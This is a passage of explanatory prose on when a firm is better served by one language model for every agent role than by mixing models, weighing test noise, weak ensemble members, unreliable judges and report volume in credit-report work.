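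Using one model everywhere is the better choice when it leads at every job, or trails by too little for the tests to detect reliably. Suppose the firm's model is the best at answering and evaluating, but another model scores 1 point higher at planning on a 100-task test. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it wouldn't justify maintaining a second set of prompts and a second contract.

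The same is true when the alternatives are much weaker. A weak model can still be useful in one narrow job, as the mathematics specialist was, but adding its answers to a vote or a blend will usually make the result worse. A firm that can afford a stronger model for every agent should test that before testing a mix of weaker ones.

Collecting answers from several models also makes little sense if nobody can tell which is right. A firm can settle a disagreement about a debt figure with a calculation or a filing, but it has no such check for whether a manufacturer's new strategy is sound, and a judge that chooses by style may pick the worse answer. If the firm can't send disagreements about strategy to an analyst, it may do better to use the answer from the model with the best record.

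Finally, mixing models is worthwhile only when there is enough work to justify the testing. A firm that writes thousands of credit reports a year can measure each model in each role and repeat the tests when the models change. With only twenty reports a year, a firm would never collect enough results to tell a good mix from a lucky one, and an analyst could check them all by hand.
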